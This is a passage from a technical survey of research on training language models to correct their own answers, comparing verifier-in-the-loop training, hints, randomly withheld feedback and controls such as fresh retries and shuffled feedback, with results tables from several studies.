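Improving the teacher did not always improve the student. When Guo and colleagues halved the weight on feedback prediction, the teacher's success rate rose from 46.7% to 49.1%, while the student's fell from 38.7% to 36.5%. The student's drop is small for three runs, but there is no sign that the teacher's extra skill carried over once the feedback was gone.

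## A gain that remained after the verifier was removed

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained a model to revise its solutions in response to a verifier's critiques. The model then solved more problems on the first attempt, before receiving any critique. This did not require the extra training objective that Song and colleagues needed before critiques substantially improved a model's first attempts. Most of the gain also appeared when the model criticised its own work during training, so it did not depend mainly on having a better verifier.

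### Training the verifier

In these experiments, a generator writes solutions and a verifier judges and criticises them. Both start as Qwen3-8B, which is a poor verifier of its own work without further training. Over successive rounds of criticism and revision, it gives the solutions higher and higher scores while their accuracy stays about the same. It finds errors much more reliably when it can also see a reference solution.

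Self-trained verification (STV) uses this difference to train the verifier. It needs two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a verdict and a critique. The teacher reads the same text plus the reference solution. For every token of the critique, each copy has its own probability:

- student: π(token | problem, attempt, earlier tokens)
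- teacher: π(token | problem, attempt, reference solution, earlier tokens)

Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to write what it would have written if it had seen the solution. The student generates the training text itself, so it learns from its own mistakes in criticising. It also receives a reward for each correct verdict. After training, the student serves as the verifier and needs no reference solution.

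Simpler methods did not work as well. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, and having the student imitate the teacher's finished critiques did not help at all.

One test problem defines a sequence whose first 2,020 terms are the numbers 1 to 2,020. Each later term is the average of the previous 2,020, and the question asks for the limit, rounded down. The generator took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010, but the right answer is 1,347. The untrained verifier accepted this solution. The trained verifier rejected it on the grounds that repeated averaging leads to a different limit, but did not give the answer. But its critiques are not always sound. In a problem about a slow watch, it marked an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct value.

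Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier on two groups of about 150 maths problems each. The original Qwen3-8B solved each "hard" problem less than 20% of the time and never solved the "hardest" ones in their samples. With the original model as the generator, accuracy on the hard group reached 27.4% after up to 20 rounds with the trained verifier, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest group it reached 5.5%, about twice the accuracy with the untrained verifier.

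Part of this improvement came from the critiques rather than from better verdicts. In a separate test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones. On the hard group, untrained critiques then raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and trained critiques added another 3.2 points.

### Putting the verifier in the generator's training

The next step, verifier-in-the-loop training, teaches the generator to use the critiques. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier returns a verdict and a critique. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it with the critique in its context. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or they reach the round limit. An answer checker then grades the last solution, and the generator earns a reward if that solution is correct. Training updates only the generator's weights.

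The verifier decides when to stop, so if it accepts a wrong solution, the generator gets no chance to correct it. If the verifier rejects a right solution, the generator may replace it with a wrong one and lose the reward. In RLEF and in most of Song and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the model never received a critique of a right answer.

Wu and Raghunathan first trained the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers until it stopped improving, then continued training with the verifier in the loop. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, without the verifier. The last column is the average of the two groups.

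| First-attempt accuracy (%) | Hardest | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 10.7 | 36.7 | 23.7 |
| After further training with the verifier | 14.7 | 47.7 | 31.2 |

Continuing the ordinary training instead produced no gain. Wu and Raghunathan describe this comparison both as equal in training steps and as equal in computation. The two measures differ because a step in the loop involves writing more solutions, but this probably matters little for a model that had already stopped improving.

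The trained generator also did better when it still had the verifier. By the final round it solved 27.3% of the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the generator given more ordinary training. Its average over the hard and hardest groups was 43.3%, which implies about 59% on the hard group.

All of these problems were difficult for the original model, so the results do not show how the training affects performance on easier ones. The remaining gain is in first attempts. The generator may have become better at catching mistakes while writing its first solution, or it may have become better at mathematics in general. Testing whether it still corrects finished answers would require asking it for revisions without the trained verifier.

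### When the model criticises itself in training

In another run, the generator wrote its own critiques during training. It never saw a reference solution or a critique based on one, although the reward still required an answer key. First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. This 6.1-point gain is about four fifths of the 7.5 points gained by training with the trained verifier. The 1.4-point difference is small enough that another training run could reverse the order.

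Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the loop accounts for most of the improvement in first attempts, and that the trained verifier matters mainly in later rounds. The rows in their table of later rounds do not all use the same verifier, so comparing them needs care. The table groups methods by whether they use reference solutions at any stage. The run with self-criticism is in the group that never does, so it cannot have used the trained verifier in later rounds and must have relied on its own critiques. The same reasoning applies to the generator with ordinary training only. A third method trains the generator to continue from the first half of a reference solution, and it is unclear which verifier that method used.

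| Training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) | Source of critiques in use | Net share of errors corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 23.7 | 30.4 | Probably the model itself | 9 |
| Loop with its own critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 | The model itself | 14 |
| Continuing half-finished reference solutions | 29.1 | 38.5 | Unclear | 13 |
| Loop with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 | The trained verifier | 18 |

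Wu and Raghunathan's headline result fits this reading. They report that training in the loop raised final accuracy by 33%, which implies a baseline of about 32.6%, not the 30.4% in the table. In that comparison, therefore, the ordinary generator probably used the trained verifier too.

The verifier has its own weights, so its critiques are external feedback even though it started as a copy of the model. The run with self-criticism is therefore the clearest case of intrinsic self-correction in the table. Over 20 rounds, the model gained 9.6 points using only its own critiques, and it corrected a larger net share of its errors than after ordinary training. No answer key was used to stop the dialogue, so the gain is net of any right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. But this model had no external feedback in its context during training, so the run doesn't test whether a gain lasts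 once that feedback is removed. Its training resembles SCoRe and PAG more than training on a verifier's critiques.

For the generator trained with external feedback, Wu and Raghunathan removed the verifier for the first attempts but kept it for the later rounds. They give no figure for this generator criticising its own answers, so their results don't show whether the habit of correcting finished answers also survives the loss of feedback. The figure could be higher than 39.4%, because the generator had practised with better critiques, or lower, because it had never practised with its own.

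The meaning of the row for half-finished reference solutions also depends on which critiques that model used in later rounds. If it used its own, it gained almost as much from them (9.4 points) as the model that had practised self-criticism, which would mean that practice in the loop added little to correction itself. If it used the trained verifier's, the two rows are not comparable.

### How this experiment differs from two-turn training

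In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, ordinary two-turn training with critiques mostly failed to improve first attempts more than training on single answers did. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Song and colleagues | Wu and Raghunathan |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Training just before the critiques | None on these tasks | Reinforcement learning until progress stopped |
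| Critic | A model with 235 billion parameters | A trained copy of the learner, or the learner itself |
| Attempts per dialogue in tests | 2 | Up to 21 |
| End of the dialogue | First right answer or last attempt | Verifier accepts or round limit |
| Reward | Sum over both attempts | Final solution only |

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation of the different results is partly a guess, though other training studies make some explanations more likely than others.

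Song and colleagues started with a model that ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers could still improve a great deal, so critiques had to outperform a method that was still working well. Wu and Raghunathan's generator had already gained what it could from ordinary training, so the effect of any new source of successful solutions could be easier to see.

 

Ordinary training has few successes to learn from on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a method like GRPO samples eight attempts. All eight fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from them. If critiques raise the chance of eventually solving the problem to 10%, the share of groups without a success falls to 43%. The model can then learn from solutions it would almost never have found alone. Wu and Raghunathan did not test whether this caused their gain.

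*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The method uses critiques only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. A critic summarises what went wrong, and the model tries again with that summary in its context. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures. If all succeed, a separate objective compares them with the earlier failed group. The model gets no feedback at test time.

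The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Li and colleagues also ran Song and colleagues' feedback modelling for comparison.

| First-attempt accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 50.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1 | 62.8 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 | 68.4 |

Giving critiques only when every attempt had failed was enough to improve first attempts by about 7 points over GRPO on both models. Part of the gain may come from extra sampling, because the comparison used equal numbers of training steps and MulFeRL uses more computation per step. The new attempts also start from the question and the summary rather than revise a particular answer.

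Hard problems alone do not seem to be enough to produce the gain. Song and colleagues trained on one set of competition problems and tested on the 2024 AIME, where the model trained on single answers solved 5.8% of problems on the first attempt and the model trained on two turns solved 2.5%. That test is small, but it shows no sign of a gain. When they trained on a harder set, two-turn training did slightly better on MATH-500, with 57.8% against 55.8%.

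A stronger critic cannot explain why Wu and Raghunathan succeeded, since Song and colleagues used a far larger one. But the critic's quality still matters in other set-ups. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B as its own critic, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 65.6%, which preserved about three fifths of the gain over GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, accuracy was 61.3%, almost the same as GRPO. Repeated attempts were therefore not enough when the critiques were poor, which is evidence against a general rule that the critic's quality doesn't matter.

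Practising self-criticism in the loop may also have helped Wu and Raghunathan's generator by improving its judgement. Chen and colleagues found that training a model only to judge its own answers can also make it better at solving problems, so better judgement could have improved the generator's first attempts. This remains untested, because Wu and Raghunathan rewarded correct final solutions, not correct judgements.

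**Credit for early answers.** A dialogue that allows corrections can weaken the incentive to be right at first. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, analyse dialogues that end at the first right answer and earn a reward if any attempt succeeds. Let *r*₁ again be the right-or-wrong reward for the first attempt, and let *V* be the chance that a later attempt succeeds after a wrong one. The expected reward after the first attempt is

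*r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*V*.

A right first attempt is therefore worth 1 − *V* more than a wrong one. In Song and colleagues' tests after training, *V* was about 0.73 on Shortest Path, so the advantage was only about 0.27. In Wu and Raghunathan's tests, the net share of errors corrected by round 20 suggests a *V* of roughly 0.18 and an advantage of about 0.82. The formula is only approximate for the latter tests because their verifier sometimes stops the dialogue at a wrong answer.

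This could explain why the chance to revise did less harm on Wu and Raghunathan's hard problems, but not why training in the loop beat ordinary training, where a correct first answer earns the full reward of 1. The loop must also have provided something that single answers did not, such as successful solutions to new problems.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows an extreme case of the same incentive. It trained a model over several turns to write programs in Dafny, whose verifier checks proofs that a program meets its specification. In one set of 800 logged dialogues, 242 programs passed on the first attempt, and only 14 of the other 558 passed later. Many of the failed dialogues ended in empty or nearly empty replacements. When repairs almost never succeed, nearly all of the reward comes from first attempts, so training over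 several turns works much like training on single answers.

How rewards are assigned to each attempt also matters. Rewarding the whole dialogue also reinforces the wrong answers that came before a successful correction. Ildiz and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on MATH, where the model had two attempts and was told whether the first was right. Rewarding each attempt for its own result favoured first-attempt success. Multiplying that reward by the chance that all later attempts fail favoured correction and gave the best accuracy after two attempts. For example, if second attempts succeed 40% of the time, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 1.

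Wu and Raghunathan's reward depends only on the final solution, which by this account should be a poor way to improve first attempts. But when Jiang and colleagues rewarded each attempt separately in PAG, first attempts were only 0.6 to 2.7 points more accurate than after training on single answers. Credit assignment is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the results differ.

More rounds give a model more chances to find a solution worth learning from, but the benefit seems to shrink quickly. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose rapidly with the first few rounds of critiques in training and then levelled off, while the compute required kept growing. Jiang and colleagues trained PAG with up to four attempts instead of two, which raised accuracy after eight attempts by 1.0 point. These results make it doubtful that two turns were simply too few for Song and colleagues.

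**Base model.** Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length before these experiments, so it could use a habit from the correction rounds, such as rechecking a doubtful step, within its first solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually writes shorter solutions and may have had less opportunity to use such habits. Li and colleagues' comparison gives some reason to think the base model matters, since feedback modelling raised accuracy over GRPO by 1.5 points on Qwen3-4B but lowered it by 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B. However, Song and colleagues used neither model, and differences this small could have other causes.

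The best-supported explanation for the gain is the combination of prior training and hard problems, because MulFeRL produced a similar gain by using critiques only where ordinary training had no successes to learn from. A direct test would apply two-turn training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same critic and problems, once starting from the original model and once after ordinary training had stopped helping.

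## Withholding help at random during training

A model that always gets feedback in training may come to depend on it, but without any feedback it may produce too few successful revisions to learn from. Giving feedback on some correction turns and withholding it on others might avoid both problems. Researchers have mostly tried this with other kinds of help, such as rules, hints and general advice, and models often learned more when the help was sometimes withheld than when it was always given. The same may not be true of feedback, because a rule applies to many problems but feedback concerns a single answer.

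### A translation task with missing rules

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, trained a small model to translate between invented alphabets while its context contained some of the translation rules. The training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covered only the model's answer, so the model never practised reproducing the rules.

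A translation has several levels. At each level, the first character of the string moves to the end, and then a phrasebook replaces each pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet. For example, suppose the string is ABCD and the first phrasebook turns BC into fe and DA into gh. Moving the first character gives BCDA, which the phrasebook turns into fegh. At the second level, the same move gives eghf. If the second phrasebook turns eg into RQ and hf into SP, the final translation is RQSP.

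Because of the shifts, each character of the result depends on four characters of the original after two levels, and on ten after the five levels that Zhu and colleagues used. Each alphabet has ten characters, so there are ten billion possible combinations of ten characters, too many for a model to memorise. But a model can learn the rules in the five phrasebooks, since there are only 500 in total.

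Zhu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model could write only a fixed number of placeholder tokens before its answer, not the intermediate strings. They first taught it to use phrasebooks in its context, training it on at least 300,000 different sets of phrasebooks with one example each, so it had little chance to memorise any of them. They then trained the model on one new set under five conditions and tested it with no rules in its context.

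| Rules in the context during training | Result without rules |
|---|---|
| None | Needs about ten times as many examples |
| All the rules that the example needs | Fails |
| The needed rules, with 20% left out at random | Perfect on new strings |
| The needed rules and some others, with the share left out rising from 0 to 100% | Near-perfect, with the fewest examples |
| Wrong rules, on the same rising schedule | Fails |

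In the fourth condition, which Zhu and colleagues call annealing, the share of missing rules rose steadily over the first 60% of training and then stayed at 100%. They plot the results as curves, and the curves for several of the failing conditions overlap near the level of random guessing. They also say the task is too hard for this model to learn from examples alone, so the factor of ten may understate how much the rules helped.

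The success of training with 20% of the rules missing is surprising, because every training example still contained most of its rules and the test contained none. The model must have learned each rule separately, from the examples that omitted it, and then combined them.

### Why the model learned only some rules

Zhu and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the context during training but that no training string needed. They set aside some rules from one phrasebook for this purpose. After training, the model did no better than chance on strings that did need those rules, and the result was the same for each of the five phrasebooks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model learns a rule from its context only if leaving the rule out increases the training loss. This also explains why training with full help failed, since the model needed the rules but could always look them up, so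 remembering them would not have lowered the loss.

The rules that remain in the context make the missing one easier to learn. Suppose only the rule for eg is missing from the example above. The model can work out everything up to eghf, and the right answer then shows that eg must become RQ. If many rules are missing, a wrong answer could come from any of them, so the training update is less likely to change the right one. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified mathematical model of the network. The more rules they left out, the less often the update pointed to the right rule, and averaging over more examples only partly made up for it. Annealing may work well because it starts with nearly all the rules in place.

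The model also had to be able to use the rules before it could learn them. Annealing failed when Zhu and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, which taught the model to read phrasebooks. For correction, this suggests that a model should first learn to use feedback before going without it.

After training, the model could apply the rules but not recite them. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the left half of a rule, it supplied the right half at most about 3% of the time, compared with 1 to 1.6% for guessing. A model might likewise learn a critic's way of checking answers without being able to write the critic's comments, so asking it for a critique could fail to show what it has learned.

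### Hints that lose their influence

The translation model learned by imitating right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Hints can help when all of those attempts fail, and in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) give them only then. The model writes each hint itself from a reference solution, and makes it more detailed if its attempts keep failing. Three models trained this way and tested without hints scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher on average than the same models trained with GRPO.

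These updates make successful solutions more probable when the hint is in the context, so any improvement without hints has to come through the weights shared by both cases. Liao and colleagues report that removing the hint from the context before the update makes training much less stable. Song and colleagues removed the critique in self-distillation and accepted the resulting bias.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Teach to Learn* that hints of this kind can also do harm. In their method, the model attempts each problem eight times without help. If every attempt fails, it writes four hints from the reference solution and makes eight new attempts with each hint. The model can learn only from the hinted attempts on such a problem. The updates from hinted and unaided attempts often pointed in nearly unrelated directions. With several hints per problem, accuracy without hints rose faster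 at first but later declined.

To limit this effect, Wang and colleagues multiply the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight β. Let *n* be the share of problems on which every unaided attempt fails, and *m* the share on which some succeed and some fail, both averaged over recent steps. The weight is

β = κ × (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^5,

with an upper limit of 1, where κ sets the overall strength. With κ = 1, the weight is 0.33 when *n* is four times *m*, and only 0.03 when the two are equal. Hints therefore lose most of their influence once the model can learn from its unaided attempts.

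The table compares this adaptive schedule with simpler ones. It gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on nine maths tests, always without hints.

| Training | Accuracy without hints (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| GRPO, no hints | 47.6 |
| Hints with a constant weight | 45.0 |
| Hints with a weight that falls steadily | 48.3 |
| Hints with a weight that falls exponentially in stages | 51.3 |
| Hints with the adaptive weight | 53.8 |

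When hinted attempts had a constant weight, the model did 2.6 points worse than with no hints, even though it had also attempted every problem unaided. So unaided practice alone was not enough to make the hints useful. However, these schedules change how much the hinted attempts count, not how often hints appear, so they do not test random withholding.

### Measuring how much a solution depends on its hint

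Some hints leave most of the work to the model, and others do it for the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the advice to try factoring an expression with a hint that gives the factors. They define the hint reliance of a solution as

log π(solution | question, hint) − log π(solution | question).

A reliance of 0 means the solution is equally probable with and without the hint, and a reliance of 3 means the hint makes it about 20 times as probable.

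Let *p* be the model's chance of solving the problem without the hint, *p*ₕ its chance with the hint, and *R* the average reliance of its correct hinted solutions. Xia and colleagues show that

*R* = log(*p*ₕ/*p*) + *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct solutions that the model writes with the hint and those it writes without it. A divergence cannot be negative, so

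*p* ≥ *p*ₕ × e^(−*R*).

If the model solves a problem half the time with a hint and *R* is 1, it must solve the problem at least 18% of the time without the hint. If *R* is 5, the bound guarantees only 0.3%.

Xia and colleagues treat low reliance as a sign that success will transfer to the question without the hint. But *p* is the chance of success before the update, so the bound does not show how much the model will learn from the hinted solution. The bound also means that reliance cannot be low on a problem the model almost never solves. If a hint raises the chance of success from 1% to 50%, *R* is at least log 50, or 3.9, no matter how well written the hint is. A better hint can only reduce *D*, by leading to the kind of correct solution the model would sometimes write alone.

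The measure seems useful in practice. Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints, rewarding it for hints that produced a mixture of successes and failures. In the full method, they also penalised reliance, averaged per token, and the hints became shorter and more general. For one geometry question, the hint written with the penalty took 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The hint written without the penalty took 108 words and set up the coordinates and equations.

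| Average accuracy on six maths tests, without hints (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Hints without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Hints with the reliance penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The penalty added only 0.9 and 1.5 points, and each training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO.

The same measure could apply to a correction turn by comparing the probability of a successful revision with and without the critique in the context, keeping the question and the first answer in both cases. Low reliance would mean that the model might have made the same revision without the critique. Lin and colleagues already use something similar, giving each token less weight the more it depends on the critique.

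### Leaving out general advice at random

In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing random withholding in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reviewed the model's attempts and could write or revise advice for each type of task, such as how to find and place the second of two objects. For each group of attempts, the training program decided at random whether to include the advice. The probability of including it varied by type of task but never exceeded 0.5.

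All attempts in a group had the same prompt, which avoids the instability that Yuan and colleagues found when help varied within a group.

In tests without advice, the model succeeded on 93.9% of tasks. A model that had always received advice in training succeeded on 86.0%, and one that had never received it succeeded on 86.7%. The first two figures give equal weight to the six types of task; averaged the same way, the third would be 84.6%. Constant advice therefore made little difference either way, while advice that was missing at least half the time helped considerably.

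GPT-5.5 also adjusted the probabilities of giving advice as the model improved, and in one run it lowered their average almost to zero partway through training. The gain may come from this gradual withdrawal as much as from the random choice. Success also depended on the quality of the advice, falling to 79.8% when Zhang, Hu and colleagues stopped testing new advice on separate tasks before using it.

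### Rules, advice and verdicts

The phrasebook rules and the household advice are both reusable. The rule that turns eg into RQ is the same in every string, and advice about placing a second object applies to many tasks. A model can store this knowledge in its weights and use it after the help is removed.

Telling a model that its answer to one problem was wrong does little to help it judge its answer to another. It can't memorise the verdicts that are withheld, so it would have to learn to reach them by checking its answers itself.

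Withholding a verdict increases the training loss if the model fails to correct an answer it would have corrected with it. This meets Zhu and colleagues' condition for learning, but the model must also be able to work out the verdict from the question and its own answer. Random withholding should therefore work best on problems where answers are easy to check, such as logical formulas.

A critique of a program can include advice that applies to many programs, such as a reminder to test on empty input, and corrections specific to that program, such as a remark that line 12 should add 1. A model could learn the general advice from critiques that are sometimes missing, much as it learned the household advice. GPT-5.5 had already generalized from specific mistakes when it wrote the household advice, because it looked for failures that recurred across many attempts.

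The translation experiment also withheld only part of the help at a time, which made each missing rule easier to learn. Withholding parts of critiques would be closer to what worked there than withholding verdicts, because a verdict is a single piece of information and can't be divided. A critique could, for example, identify the wrong step without explaining how to repair it.

### When revising pays without a verdict

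Without a verdict, a model has to decide whether to revise at all. The condition for revision to raise average accuracy also applies to a single answer. If *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *f* the fix rate and *b* the break rate, revising pays only if

*qf* > (1 − *q*)*b*.

With *q* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the two sides are 0.06 and 0.07, so the model does better on average if it keeps its answer. If a reliable verdict marks the answer as wrong, *q* becomes 1 and revising can only help.

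Solving the inequality for *q* gives a threshold:

*q* > *b*/(*f* + *b*).

With these numbers, revising an answer helps on average when its chance of being wrong is above one third. The average answer falls just below this threshold, so the model benefits if it can pick out the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model flags half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. It then revises 15 wrong answers and 7 right ones. If *f* and *b* stay the same for these answers, it fixes 3 and breaks 0.7, a net gain of 2.3, whereas revising all 100 would give a net loss of 1.

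Revision can also become worthwhile if the model gets better at repairing wrong answers, even if it still cannot detect its errors. At *q* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, revising every answer raises accuracy once *f* exceeds 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. Turns with feedback could improve *f* by letting the model practise repairing answers it knows are wrong. But they do not require the model to estimate *q*, because the verdict already shows whether the answer is wrong.

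### One skill or two habits

The main objection to mixed training is that the model can see whether its context contains feedback. It can therefore learn one response for each kind of turn. If *w* is the withholding rate, training maximises

(1 − *w*) × (reward with feedback) + *w* × (reward without feedback).

If the model can adjust how it responds with and without feedback independently, the best response in one case does not depend on the other. With the numbers above, the model does best with feedback by revising the answers marked as wrong. Without feedback, a model that cannot detect its errors does best by keeping every answer. Changing *w* changes how often the model practises each behaviour, but does not reward combining them. Training on one kind of turn can still improve the other through the shared weights, but the objective does not require it.

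Once a model always keeps its first answer, the habit is hard to unlearn because its attempts contain no revisions for the reward to strengthen. Kumar and colleagues saw a model collapse into this habit under ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts without feedback. If training mixed turns with and without feedback, the turns with feedback would still produce both successful and failed revisions, so they could come to provide nearly all of the learning. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance when training with hints, even though the model also practiced every problem without them.

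In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's control model to follow corrections from a language model that watched it move. An unknown drift disturbed each movement, and the feedback described how to compensate, for example by pushing slightly to the right. In 10% of the training clips, they replaced the feedback with a statement that there was none and used the robot's original plan as the target. These clips taught the robot to leave its plan alone when it received no feedback, so its response depended strongly on whether feedback was present.

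In tests with reworded requests and a constant drift, the trained robot succeeded in 56% of episodes with feedback and 1% without it. With a random drift, the figures were 49% and 14%. The researchers wanted the robot to respond to feedback in this way, and it had little way to identify the drift on its own. A language model rewarded for correct revisions would face a different task, because it can reread its answer and would have an incentive to find errors. Still, the experiment suggests that withholding feedback does not in itself teach correction. What the model learns also depends on what training requires it to do when feedback is missing.

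There is also some evidence against the objection. Wu and Raghunathan point out that their generator could have earned a high reward by relying on the verifier in later rounds, with no obvious pressure to improve its first attempts. Its first attempts improved anyway, so a model does not always learn only what the objective requires. However, this gain was in first attempts rather than revisions.

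A developer could also train detection directly on the turns without feedback, by adding the reward for correct self-judgement that Jiang and colleagues used in PAG. This reward would give the model an incentive to estimate *q*, while the turns with feedback could improve its repairs. Combining the two in this way remains a proposal.

A brief search of the literature found no study that trained a language model with external feedback on a random share of correction turns and then measured how well it revised its answers without feedback. Li and colleagues varied the number of revision rounds in training from zero to five, but every round included feedback. Song and colleagues came closer by combining outside critiques with the model's own, but they did not train the model on the revisions that followed its own critiques.

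## Telling learned self-correction apart from a second try

After training, a model may turn more wrong answers into right ones without being any better at correcting. Any second attempt fixes some errors by luck, and a model that has become better at solving problems will fix more of them just by starting again. To control for this, researchers can have the model answer the question a second time without seeing its earlier answer. They can also give it shuffled feedback, which was meant for a different answer, to test how much the improvement depends on the content of the feedback.

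*When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026) used both controls and then trained the model on its successful second attempts. The study was a small student project for a Stanford course, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so its results are weak evidence about larger models. But the controls would suit a test of mixed training on models of any size.

### Six ways to retry a puzzle

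In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine the given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once, and a program checks the answer. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 43, one answer is 9 × 5 − 2. Yao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,000 solved puzzles, then had it attempt 500 puzzles eight times each. It was right on 8.6% of single attempts (pass@1) and solved 40.8% of the puzzles at least once in eight attempts. About 98% of its failures were valid expressions with the wrong value.

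Yao took 800 of the failed attempts and had the model retry each one under six conditions.

| Condition | What the model reads besides the puzzle | Successes out of 800 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh try | An instruction to make a fresh attempt | 55 | 6.88 |
| Localised feedback | The failed attempt and, for example, the value it reached | 38 | 4.75 |
| Generic feedback | The failed attempt and a statement that it is incorrect | 34 | 4.25 |
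| Shuffled feedback | The failed attempt and localised feedback on another failed attempt | 30 | 3.75 |
| Error class | The failed attempt and the kind of error | 23 | 2.88 |
| Targeted feedback | The failed attempt, its distance from the target and advice to search for another expression | 20 | 2.50 |

Fresh tries did best in the first run and in two smaller repeats. Over all three runs they succeeded 100 times out of 1,300, compared with 56 for localised feedback. Localised feedback beat shuffled feedback by only 8 successes out of 800, which could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that this model used the details of the feedback. The shuffled messages all came from failed attempts and so still correctly marked the model's answer as wrong, which means this comparison can't show whether that verdict helped.

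### When feedback beats a fresh try

Seeing a failed attempt in the context can make a model less likely to succeed when it retries. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small code models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. Models that could see their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh tries. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of the tasks at first, 68.8% after retries with test results, and 74.9% after fresh tries, so the 12.2-point gain from retrying with test results doesn't show that the feedback helped.

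İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, separately measured the harm of showing a model its failed program and the benefit of showing it test results. The experiment used 290 cases in which a code model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed a task eight times. Retries that showed only the failed program solved 8 cases. Adding real test results raised this to 26, while adding uninformative text in the same format raised it to 11. Fresh tries, made without the failed program, also solved 26. The information in the test results helped, but only enough to offset the harm of seeing the failed program.

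Stronger models can gain more from feedback than from fresh attempts. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models make 24 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and science, and checked each answer. With feedback, each attempt usually started from the last answer and the checker's response. In *AnalogPortBench*, Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to adapt electronic circuits to a new manufacturing process in up to three attempts, with or without simulation results.

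| Solved within the allowed attempts (%) | Fresh tries | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, programming | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, programming | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, four mixed tests | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, four mixed tests | 78.2 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, circuits | 32 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, circuits | 30 | 56 |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that size alone makes feedback useful. The kind of retry matters too. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) had models with 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only the lines that failing tests pointed to. This succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, while rewriting random lines succeeded in 1.1% and writing a fresh program in 10.1%. The edits averaged 22 tokens and the fresh programs 371. Sixteen edits therefore used about as many tokens as one fresh program, but they solved only 6.8%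 of the cases.

### What remained after training on the successes

Yao then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on the successful retries from four of the conditions and tested them without feedback.

| Training examples | Successful retries | pass@1 (%) | Solved at least once in eight tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 8.6 | 40.8 |
| Fresh tries | 55 | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| Localised feedback | 38 | 10.8 | 40.2 |
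| Shuffled feedback | 30 | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| Targeted feedback | 20 | 11.6 | 41.4 |

Training on fresh tries nearly doubled pass@1, while training on localised feedback did no better than training on shuffled feedback. The pass@1 figures appear to rest on one answer per puzzle, so the rise from 8.6% to 10.8% is a difference of 11 puzzles out of 500, which could be chance. The fresh-try model's gain is much clearer, at 41 more puzzles than the starting model. But given eight tries per puzzle, it solved no more than the starting model did, so it mostly became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve sometimes.

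The fresh-try model had 55 successes to learn from and the localised-feedback model only 38, so a model could score better just because it had more examples. The other rows don't show this trend, since 20 targeted repairs led to a slightly higher score than 38 localised ones, but those differences are only a few puzzles.

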